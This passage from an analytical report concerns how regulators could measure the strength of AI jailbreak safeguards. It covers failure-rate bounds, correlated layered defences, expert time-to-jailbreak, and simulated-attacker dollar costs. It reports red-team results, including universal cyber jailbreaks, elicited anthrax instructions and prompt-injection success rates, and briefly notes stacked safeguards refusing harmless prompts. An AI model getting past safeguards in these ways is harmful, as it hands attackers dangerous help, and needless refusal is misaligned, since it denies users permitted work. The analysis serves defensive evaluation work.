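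Researchers disagree about how far such a formula can extrapolate. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that α drifts upwards as attempts accumulate. If so, a fixed α would understate the share of goals that eventually break. His alternative, fitted to 100 variants of each request with 300 answers to each variant, predicted results for 10,000 variants with one answer each on small open-weight models. The fit used more answers than the test it predicted, so it would not reduce the amount of testing needed. The dispute hardly matters for a tenfold extrapolation, given an average error below 2 points, but it might for a hundredfold one. Neither study covered a current frontier system either, so a regulator who relied on either formula should require an occasional full-length test to check it.

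Another approach is to estimate the tiny probabilities of harmful answers directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When each model gave its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests with Llama and 63.9% with Qwen. With Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to only 27.1%.

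To avoid generating 10,000 answers, the team used importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They built a deliberately unsafe version of each model, collected answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer or an authorised auditor would have to run it. It also measures one exact wording at a time, and the team found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

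The remaining problem is to predict the risk across many different requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated, for each request in a small test, how likely the model was to produce harmful content about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They fitted a line to how quickly the ten highest probabilities rose as the test grew, then extended it to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

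An error of up to tenfold is acceptable for deciding whether a risk is negligible, but far too large for telling whether a firm improved by a third since last quarter. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Requests from people seeking weapons are probably the least likely to resemble a sample of past traffic.

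### What zero failures can prove

A test that finds no failures has an observed rate of 0%, but the true rate may be higher. The chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in that many attempts would be less than 5%.

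Two firms can rank differently by the bound than by their observed failure rates. Suppose one firm finds no failures in 30 attempts and another finds three in 3,000. The first can rule out only rates above about 10%, while the second can rule out rates above about 0.26%. A return that gives a rate of zero therefore also has to give the number of attempts.

A bound on the success rate of a single attempt gives weak assurance when an attacker can retry. To show that someone with 100 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, a firm would need to establish a per-attempt rate below about 0.05%, which takes about 5,800 test attempts with no successes. In general, the test needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attack it is meant to rule out. In a baseline run by Nguyen and colleagues, a language-model judge found no successes when Llama 2 answered 50 harmful requests, which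 is consistent with a success rate of up to 6%. When they drew 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, so the judge may have overcounted successes, but a rate of only 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result.

The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked one heavily protected model 300 times, with three runs at each of 100 goals, and never succeeded. If all 300 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. If the three runs at a goal always ended the same way, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the bound would be 3%. The correct bound is probably in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search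 budget, rather than a measured zero. Statisticians would call this a censored result, because the test stopped before any failure appeared and so gives only a lower bound on the effort a successful attack would take.

A judge that misses failures weakens the bound further. With the 23.6% miss rate that FAR.AI measured for its own judge, the bound rises from 3 ÷ n to about 3.9 ÷ n, so 300 attempts with no detected failure rule out only failure rates above 1.3%.

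These statistics apply only to attacks like those in the sample. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. The coding result supports an upper bound of about 1.5% for the coding environment, but no bound for the graphical interface. Misuse attackers choose methods they expect to work, so a bound from randomly drawn attacks is least reliable for the attacks that matter most to a regulator.

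### Why the miss rates of layers don't multiply

Few tests are long enough to show that a whole system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. It is tempting to get there by arithmetic instead. If a safety classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and the model's trained refusals miss 10%, then multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 1%. That is right only if the two layers fail independently. For two layers that see the same input, the exact formula is:

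combined miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With two 10% miss rates, a correlation of 0.5 gives a combined rate of 5.5%. With perfect correlation the combined rate is 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. Positive correlation is likely when the same requests are hard for both layers to detect, or when the developer trained both on similar examples.

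In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this correlation. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful goals, three times, and then attacked the combined safeguards. Without any added safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of goals. An eight-billion-parameter safety classifier cut this to 3%. With each of the other six safeguards, the success rate stayed between 65% and 75%.

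Because the classifier accounted for nearly all of the blocking, the team also tested the other six safeguards as a stack. The attack succeeded on 57% of goals. Multiplying its success rates against each of the six alone would have given about 14%. Part of the gap exists because all six rates include refusals by the same underlying model, which multiplication counts six times. A more careful method, counting only the goals on which every safeguard had failed when tested alone, gave 47%, still too low.

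Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap to interactions between the layers, but chance probably contributed too. Each run of the attack on the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of goals, and the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62, so both would succeed on only about 67% of goals. Requiring success in six runs excludes still more goals by chance.

Differences in how easy goals are to achieve slow the rise of a retry curve. They also make safeguards fail together, so correlated failures alone are not strong evidence of a shared weakness. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the classifier, failures had an average correlation of 0.585. Two runs against no safeguard agreed at least as closely, with the same figure of 0.62 given above. About 71% of the association between safeguards disappeared once the researchers allowed for how easy each goal was to achieve on the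 unprotected model.

Combining layers also increased refusals of harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Multiplying or adding up single-layer results can therefore understate both how often a stack misses misuse and how often it refuses harmless prompts.

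The safety classifier failed so rarely that its correlation with the other layers was almost impossible to estimate. The full stack, including the classifier, failed on 2.3% of goals, against 3.0% for the classifier alone, a difference too small to interpret. On a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of goals even without added safeguards. Three estimates of the correlation between repeated runs on this model were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, and none of the 300 attempts against the full stack succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that this kind of analysis is informative for weak defences but not for strong ones, and they leave the problem open.

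The classifier's 3% was also specific to one attack. A second attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it on 19% of goals. These were small, old models facing two kinds of attack, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems, but the statistical difficulty does, and it is worse for better safeguards. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss 1 request in 10,000. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise that to about 11 in 10,000. Even with that correlation, a test of 1,000 requests would show no joint failure about a third of the time, so a firm could easily report 1 in 10,000 in good faith.

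## Expert testing: hours needed to find a jailbreak

Expert testers can study each reply and change their approach, as a real attacker would, while scripted tests cannot. The usual measure is how long a skilled person takes to find an attack that works. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, for example, but a rate like this gives little idea of how long an attacker would need to find one of the other 8.5%, or to invent a new one.

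AISI measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak because its experts have broken every system they have tested, so a yes-or-no result would be the same for every system. But Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, called time "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and said the team was working on better ones.

### AISI's timings

The best-known timings are from AISI, which reported in December 2025 that testers took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and 7 hours to jailbreak a later one. The two attacks worked about equally well, but the first was already public and the testers had to invent the second. This is good evidence that the later system's developer had closed off an easy route. It doesn't show that inventing a jailbreak had become forty times harder, because the 10 minutes didn't include inventing one.

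AISI gives only one time for each system, and search times depend heavily on luck. Suppose that two systems are equally hard to break, and that a tester has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. The probability that two single timings differ by a factor of r or more is then:

probability = 2 ÷ (1 + r)

Luck alone would produce a gap of at least 40-fold about 5% of the time, so it probably doesn't explain the gap here. It would produce a gap of at least tenfold 18% of the time, which makes smaller gaps hard to interpret. Davies said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. If each figure came from one search, this tenfold gap could easily be chance. A real difference is still likely, because AISI also found that some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can look up.

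The type of request mattered even more than the provider. On one model, Davies's team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Developers have put their strongest safeguards around biology, and AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without affecting ordinary users. A regulator would need separate times for biological misuse and the other categories, because the average of the two, about two and a half hours, would be far from both.

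AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). It used data from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and resistance by the average success rate of a selection of the competitors' attacks. The result applies only indirectly to the hours needed to find a jailbreak, but it suggests that a regulator can't judge a firm's safeguards by how advanced its model is. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort that developers put into them.

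### Results from 2026

The UK AISI research blog lists no newer side-by-side timings up to late November 2026, so the later results come mainly from developers' own reports. In April, OpenAI reported that AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards. AISI could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

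AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. By contrast, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models whose safeguards held against FAR.AI's simulated attackers that summer. Both results can be right, since AISI's experts had information that outsiders lack. But a regulator who saw only FAR.AI's result might have thought the safeguards had no serious weaknesses left.

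Testers had less success with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for how much prohibited help an attack unlocked and how far it weakened the model. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

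The card doesn't say how many hours the four firms worked, which makes their result hard to use. The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. If the firms spent 400 hours and found nothing, the rate of discovery is probably below 3 per 400 hours, or one every 133 hours. If they spent only 40 hours, that limit rises to one every 13 hours, which would not clearly distinguish Astra from the systems that AISI broke in six or seven hours.

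### Combining several testers' times

A search that ends without a jailbreak gives a censored result, just as a run of failed attempts does. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They solve it with survival analysis, which uses the time each patient is known to have survived. For safeguards, "survival" means a tester has not yet got past them.

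Every tester must start with the same version of the system and the same background material, and timing must start at the same point, such as when the tester first gets access. Testers also need the same definition of success, for example a jailbreak that works on 75% of a fixed list of goals. They must work separately, because a tester who hears about a colleague's discovery can repeat it in minutes. Those who haven't succeeded should stop only at a time limit set in advance, because survival analysis assumes that people who leave early had the same prospects as those who carry on. If testers quit because they are getting nowhere, the estimated time will be too short.

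Suppose five testers each have up to 20 hours to find a jailbreak in a system. Three succeed, one falls ill and stops after 8 hours without finding one, and one searches for the full 20 hours without success.

| Tester | Hours worked | Outcome | Estimated share of searches that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Jailbreak | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 6 | Jailbreak | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| C | 8 | Nothing found, fell ill | 60% |
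| D | 11 | Jailbreak | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | 20 | Nothing found, time ran out | 30% |

The last column is a Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate in survival analysis. When one of n testers still searching succeeds, the curve falls by 1/n of its current value. Four testers were searching at 6 hours and one succeeded, so the curve fell by a quarter. Only D and E were left at 11 hours, so D's success halved it. C left after eight hours and so counted among those searching at the first two steps, but C's departure didn't lower the curve. The median is the time at which the curve first reaches 50% or less, which is 11 hours here.

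Cruder summaries of the same test give very different figures. The fastest tester took 2 hours. The three successful searches took 6.3 hours on average, but that average leaves out the testers who found no jailbreak, so it makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. Dividing all 47 hours by the three jailbreaks gives 15.7 hours per jailbreak. This is a fair estimate of the average search time if the chance of success is the same in every hour, but it isn't comparable with a median. A firm free to choose would presumably publish the 15.7 hours, because a higher figure makes its safeguards look stronger.

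If three of the five testers had searched for 20 hours and found nothing, the curve would never have reached 50%, and the correct report would be a median of more than 20 hours. The early part of the curve may matter more for public safety than the median, because harm can start with the first attacker who succeeds. A regulator could ask what share of testers succeed within 8 hours and within 40, which would also be easier to explain than a median.

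Five testers still leave a lot of uncertainty about the median time. The chance that all five times fall on the same side of the true median is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, so the range from the fastest time to the slowest is a 94% confidence interval for the median. In the example, that interval runs from 2 hours to more than 20.

### What an hour of expert time measures

How much testing an hour represents depends on who is working and with what tools, though an hour seems a more concrete unit than an attempt. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, using custom software that sent it thousands of prompts. If four people work together for an hour, a report could count one hour or four. It would probably not count the weeks someone spent writing the software, or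 the computing time. A count of tester hours would also exclude the over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) that OpenAI used on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

Special access shortens the search for a jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI's testers see the exact wording of its policies, its safety monitor's written reasoning and the classifiers' decisions in real time. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also provided versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain protections and enforcement measures during testing. Real attackers have none of this access, and they risk losing their accounts every time a classifier flags them, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than AISI did. A regulator could measure the difference by giving one group of testers special access and a similar group ordinary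 accounts.

The testers also learn between tests. OpenAI says its private red-teamers return for launch after launch and build up their techniques. Davies said his team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If a firm's time to jailbreak stays at 7 hours for a year while the testers improve, its safeguards have probably improved too. If the time falls to 4 hours, the safeguards may be no worse than before.

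Two changes to the test would help with this. Testers could first run every jailbreak they already know, record which ones work, and start timing only when they begin looking for a new one. OpenAI ran such a check on Astra and found that previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits that met its criteria. Under this procedure, the earlier of AISI's two systems would have failed the check for known jailbreaks, and testers would then have timed a new search on both systems. The regulator could also keep an old system unchanged, including its safeguards, and have newly recruited testers attack it each year. If new testers break it faster than earlier testers did, skills or tools have improved, and the regulator can allow for that when interpreting the times for other systems.

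Even a carefully measured time to jailbreak covers only the discovery of a method. The first attacker may need 7 hours, but once that person posts the method online, everyone else may need only the 10 minutes that UK AISI spent on a public attack. A long time to jailbreak therefore offers lasting protection only if the developer finds and blocks new methods soon after they spread. Automated attacks can also replace expert hours, as AISI's research blog reported of one technique in February 2026, so a reported time becomes outdated even if the safeguards stay the same.

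### Whether a small team can supply a routine figure

Few people can do this work, and a critic could reasonably say that a handful of specialists can't produce a number for a regulator to rely on every quarter. A formula that medical researchers use to plan clinical trials shows how serious the problem is. To have an 80% chance of detecting that typical search times have changed by a factor of r between two quarters, at the usual 5% significance level, the two tests together need roughly this many successful searches:

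successful searches needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln r)²

| Change in typical time | Successful searches needed, both quarters together |
|---|---|
| Doubling | 65 |
| Fourfold | 16 |
| Tenfold | 6 |

The formula is only a rough guide when the numbers are as small as 6. To detect a doubling, a regulator would need about 33 successful searches per quarter for each system and each type of misuse. If the median search took 7 hours and the chance of success were constant, that would come to about 330 hours of work, which a government could pay for. It would be much harder to find 33 experts who haven't seen one another's results, and the searches need different experts because a tester who has already found one jailbreak in a system can't search it again independently.

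According to The New York Times, AISI has about 100 employees, many of whom turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. Salaries below the senior leaders go up to £145,000. If the two best testers left for industry, the hours AISI needs to find a jailbreak could rise sharply, and every firm's safeguards would appear to have improved.

The usual argument for a standing government team is that its consistency makes up for its small size. It can apply the same definition of a successful jailbreak and use much the same people and tools on every system. This argument is strong for comparing firms at a given time, because a more skilled team would shorten the times for all of them. It is weaker for tracking one firm over the years, because the team keeps learning. With scripted tests, a firm's trend over time is usually easier to trust than a comparison between firms.

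Consistency also requires equal access to each firm's systems, which AISI can't insist on because it has no regulatory power and works with developers by agreement. Testers are likely to find a jailbreak sooner when a firm shows them its monitors' reasoning than when it gives them only an ordinary user account, so the more cooperative firm looks less secure. A regulator that published these times would have to set the level of access by law, or firms would have good reason to share less. It would also have to publish the test rules and each tester's time, including time spent on unsuccessful searches. AISI keeps much of its research private, which may be wise for the jailbreaks themselves but makes its timings hard to check.

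The critic is probably right about a quarterly figure in hours. A small team could still sort systems into broad bands, such as under 1 hour, 1 to 10 hours, 10 to 100 hours, and nothing found in 100 hours. The bands differ by about a factor of ten, which is roughly the difference a few testers can detect. The team could repeat the test after each major release or change to the safeguards, when a new result would be most useful.

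## Simulated attackers: the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak

Few experts can do this work, but a computer can run ready-made attacks at any hour, and the cost of running them measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI published such costs in July 2026 on its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Each figure is an estimate, from FAR.AI's scripted test described earlier, of what an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit would pay to use the model before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the goals in a domain.

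*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for the other two models, if they have such a jailbreak at all. A regulator could compare these costs with a criminal group's budget, which is hard to do with a percentage. But the same test results also support costs more than ten times higher for Grok 4.5, depending on what the simulated attacker is assumed to do.

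### The cost formula

The $58 is a simple average. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and may want to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who takes attacks from the pool in random order and tries each on eight goals. The attacker drops any attack that fails on more than half of them, gives the survivors a longer test, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is:

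cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried × near-duplicate factor

The price per attempt depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for it. If a developer halves its prices, the cost of finding a jailbreak also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Early blocking is good protection, but it probably lowers the cost too, because a blocked request produces little text to pay for. When FAR.AI sent its goals without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every request before the model began to answer.

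The second factor, the average number of attempts per attack, depends on what share of attacks pass the screen. Every attack gets 8 attempts, and those that pass get 95 more, for a total of 103. If 10% pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts.

The number of attacks tried is 1 divided by the chance that a random attack passes both tests. FAR.AI had only 72 goals per domain, so it did not run the longer test and instead calculated this chance from its measured success rates. It first adjusted these rates, counting attacks that worked on half the goals or fewer as useless and those that worked on at least 90% as fully reliable.

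The last factor raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another. FAR.AI scored each pair of attacks by the share of techniques they had in common. For ten equally good jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have no techniques in common and 5.5 if every pair shares half. The reasoning is that ten variants of one trick amount to little more than one weakness. That matters to a developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix. But for an attacker who picks attacks from the pool at random, the odds of success depend only on how many of them work, so this factor arguably doesn't belong in an estimate of the attacker's spending.

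Here is the whole calculation for a hypothetical model:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.05 |
| Attempts per attack, if 10% pass the screen | 17.5 |
| Attacks tried, if 2% pass both tests | 50 |
| Near-duplicate factor | 2 |
| Expected cost | $87.50 |

An attacker who skipped the screen would make all 103 attempts with every attack and pay $515.

### Where the 103 attempts come from

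The length of the longer test comes from a standard formula for choosing a sample size. FAR.AI wanted a test that could tell an attack that works on 75% of goals from one that works on 85%. It allowed a 5% chance of passing the weaker attack and a 20% chance of rejecting the stronger one. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of attempts is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

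Rounding up gives 103. The test would need a pass mark of about 85 successes to achieve those error rates. FAR.AI's cost formula charges the attacker for a test of this size but sets the pass mark at 78, which is 75% of 103 rounded up. An attack that works on exactly 75% of goals would reach that mark nearly half the time, or a little over a third of the time after FAR.AI's markdown.

The 10-point margin is also a choice. Narrowing it to 5 points, enough to tell 75% from 80%, would take about 440 attempts and roughly quadruple the cost.

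### How the definition changes the price

The table compares three definitions. The lower two rows give the range across four domains and leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in either model.

| Definition of cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending ÷ universal jailbreaks found, all domains | $58 | $278 |
| One jailbreak in a chosen domain, with screening | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
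| One jailbreak in a chosen domain, without screening | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 |

Grok 4.5 is cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every row of the table. Timm and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time, and the order of the models never changed, so the evidence for the ranking is fairly strong. But a single trial attempt before the full test cut the typical cost for Grok 4.5 from $925 to $129, which is a good reason not to write any particular dollar amount into a regulation.

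The ranking of domains is less stable. By the simple average, Grok 4.5 was weakest in cyber, at $24 per jailbreak. For the attacker who screens, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest, at $102. A regulator who wanted to know where the firm most needed to improve would pick cyber by the first measure and chemistry by the second.

Raising the share of goals on which a universal jailbreak must work from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated cost, even though better jailbreaks should be harder to find. The higher threshold takes fewer attempts to confirm, which saved more than the longer search added. Much of the estimated cost evidently comes from proving that a jailbreak is reliable, a step an impatient attacker might skip.

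People can also leave out the definition when they repeat the number. FAR.AI's launch statement describes $58 as enough for an attack that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". Under the technical report's definition, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

### Random and expert-chosen attacks

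All these prices assume that the attacker chooses at random. FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer did far better from the same stock of techniques:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

An attacker choosing attacks at random would try about 16 on Grok 4.5 before finding a universal one, and about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker choosing from the expert's list would need one or two on Grok and two or three on Gemini. The expert did not tailor the list to any model, so a specialist in one firm's safeguards could probably do better.

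The measured gap between the two models also depends on the attacker's skill. A random attack was 3.5 times as likely to be universal against Grok 4.5 as against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but an expert-chosen attack was only 1.7 times as likely. A regulator who compared firms by random search alone would overstate Gemini's advantage against a skilled attacker. However, random selection is easier to repeat, because the expert figures depend on one person's judgement and another red-teamer might produce a different ratio.

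The two methods found largely the same weak domains in each model. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93. Two models are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a regulator could use cheap random search to find weak domains and save its experts for measuring how weak they are.

Biology was much better protected than the other domains. Expert-chosen attacks had included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the other four domains stayed about as weak or became weaker. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that developers started with biology and concentrated their voluntary commitments there, and that dangerous requests are easier to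 separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry. A single price for Grok 4.5 would hide the improvement in biology and the lack of improvement elsewhere.

### What "more than $14,200" means

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI's technical report gives the cost in every domain as more than $14,200. This is a lower bound, calculated from 1,000 random attacks with no success. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks. At that rate, an attacker would try 333 attacks on average to find one, or about 34,000 attempts if each attack gets the full test. Those attempts would cost $14,200.

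The figure therefore depends directly on how much testing FAR.AI did. If 10,000 random attacks had failed, the same calculation would have given more than $142,000. If only 100 had failed, it would have given about $1,400.

The two strongest models also have the same entry, so it cannot be used to rank them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have that entry for biology too, so by this measure all four models are equally secure there. The identical figures also suggest that FAR.AI did not use each model's own prices. The $14,200 is about 41 cents per attempt, whereas the random search on Grok 4.5 cost at most about 9 cents.

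The floor is also the same with and without screening, although screening made jailbreaks in the two weaker models roughly 5 to 11 times cheaper. If fewer than one attack in twenty passed the eight-goal screen, the numbers in the published formula would give a floor below $1,800. That is still well above the prices for the weaker models. But FAR.AI's headline gap of more than a hundredfold relies on the higher floor, and with the lower one the evidence would support a gap with Grok 4.5 of roughly tenfold. The true gap could be far larger, since both floors are only minimum costs.

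Timm and colleagues state that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are "95% confident that an attacker will have to spend at least $14.2k". Their calculation supports a weaker claim, because it sets a lower bound on the average cost over many searches, not on what a single attacker will spend. If exactly 3 attacks in 1,000 were universal, about 63% of attackers would succeed for less than the average cost, and one in ten would succeed within 35 attacks, for about $1,500.

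The bound also applies only to attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool. The pool has more than 100 million possible combinations, but AISI's experts worked outside it when they broke GPT-5.6, often within hours. Ten hours of an expert's time at a hypothetical $200 an hour would cost $2,000. Outsiders lack AISI's inside information, and Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000 in wages, which FAR.AI's prices don't include.

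### Other costs and missing attacks

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies. These can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, but each one needs its own search against the live system, which FAR.AI judged too expensive across so many attacks and goals. The exclusion matters little for Grok 4.5, which failed even this easier test, but it matters a great deal for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the reported costs of jailbreaking them are based on non-adaptive attacks, which a serious adversary would probably abandon early.

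FAR.AI did not check the answers for accuracy or uplift, so an attacker who spends $58 might get only fluent but useless answers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a group at ETH Zurich found that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while newer work at Anthropic found almost no loss in recent frontier models. Gleave concludes that developers should not rely on this loss for safety, which seems right if the loss is disappearing in the most capable models.

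The price is also lower because it assumes the attacker already has the toolkit. FAR.AI had to adapt public techniques, write software to combine them, and build a judge and a list of goals for testing them. It acknowledges that its figures are not market prices and offers them only as a relative measure of difficulty for attackers without the toolkit.

Account bans could cost an attacker more than the attempts themselves. If a developer required a $50 deposit for each account and closed an account after 20 harmful requests, the 34,000 attempts behind the $14,200 entry would use up 1,700 accounts and $85,000 in deposits. Gleave thinks bans do little at present because resellers supply new accounts cheaply, so he favours a minimum deposit. A developer that required one would get no credit for it in FAR.AI's formula.

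An attacker with one project in mind may need answers to only a few particular questions, not a universal jailbreak, and getting those answers could cost much less. When FAR.AI repeated each goal ten times with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which does not use dollar costs. Under version 1.0, no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds should reliably get a model to give usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use and describe publicly, so a model that fails is more vulnerable than it needs to be. Passing does not rule out serious weaknesses.

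FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement or use it to decide which models to test more closely. Both uses suit a pass-or-fail result better than an estimated price. A regulator would still have to define "reliably" and "easily found", and set the number of attacks. If exactly 1 in 1,000 random attacks on a model were universal, the model would have a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-attack test without a failure. A firm that could retest in private and submit its best result would eventually pass.

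The first leaderboard leaves out open-weight models while FAR.AI works out a fair standard for them. Gleave says FAR.AI's testers have never needed more than a few hours to break one. Google and OpenAI have also released newer models since July. Gray Swan publishes failure rates per attempt for some of them, but these rates do not convert into FAR.AI's prices.

### Simpler measures of cost

Other researchers have proposed cost measures with fewer assumptions. *TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as:

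cost per success = average effort per goal ÷ share of goals achieved

If attackers make 20 attempts per goal on average and achieve 25% of the goals, each success takes 80 attempts. *TRACE* then divides this by the number of attempts per success against the same model without the defence. If the unprotected model yields a success every 4 attempts, the defence makes each success take 20 times as many attempts. A ratio like this would remove most of the effect of a developer's prices, which FAR.AI's formula leaves in. However, the regulator would need access to an unprotected version, which usually only the developer has.

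The number of goals cancels out of the formula, so a firm can't improve its result by adding more goals of the same kind, but it could by having attackers make more attempts before giving up. Suppose attackers always achieve half the goals on the first attempt and never achieve the other half. If they give up on a goal after 10 attempts, the cost per success is the cost of 11 attempts. If they give up after 100, it is the cost of 101, though the safeguards are the same. Any rule that used this measure would have to specify when attackers give up.

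Computation is another possible unit. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much computation three attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. All three eventually reached a 100% success rate against one model without safety training, but the most demanding attack needed more than six times as much computation as the least demanding to succeed on half the requests. The computation needed also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model, which an overall average would hide.

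Like price, the computation needed to break a model can vary for reasons other than the strength of its safeguards. Under the most demanding attack, a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 times as much computation to break as one with half a billion. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and each query to it needs roughly 14 times as much computation, so much of the difference probably comes from size. The ten models were also small and open-weight. For a commercial system, the developer would have to supply the computing figures.

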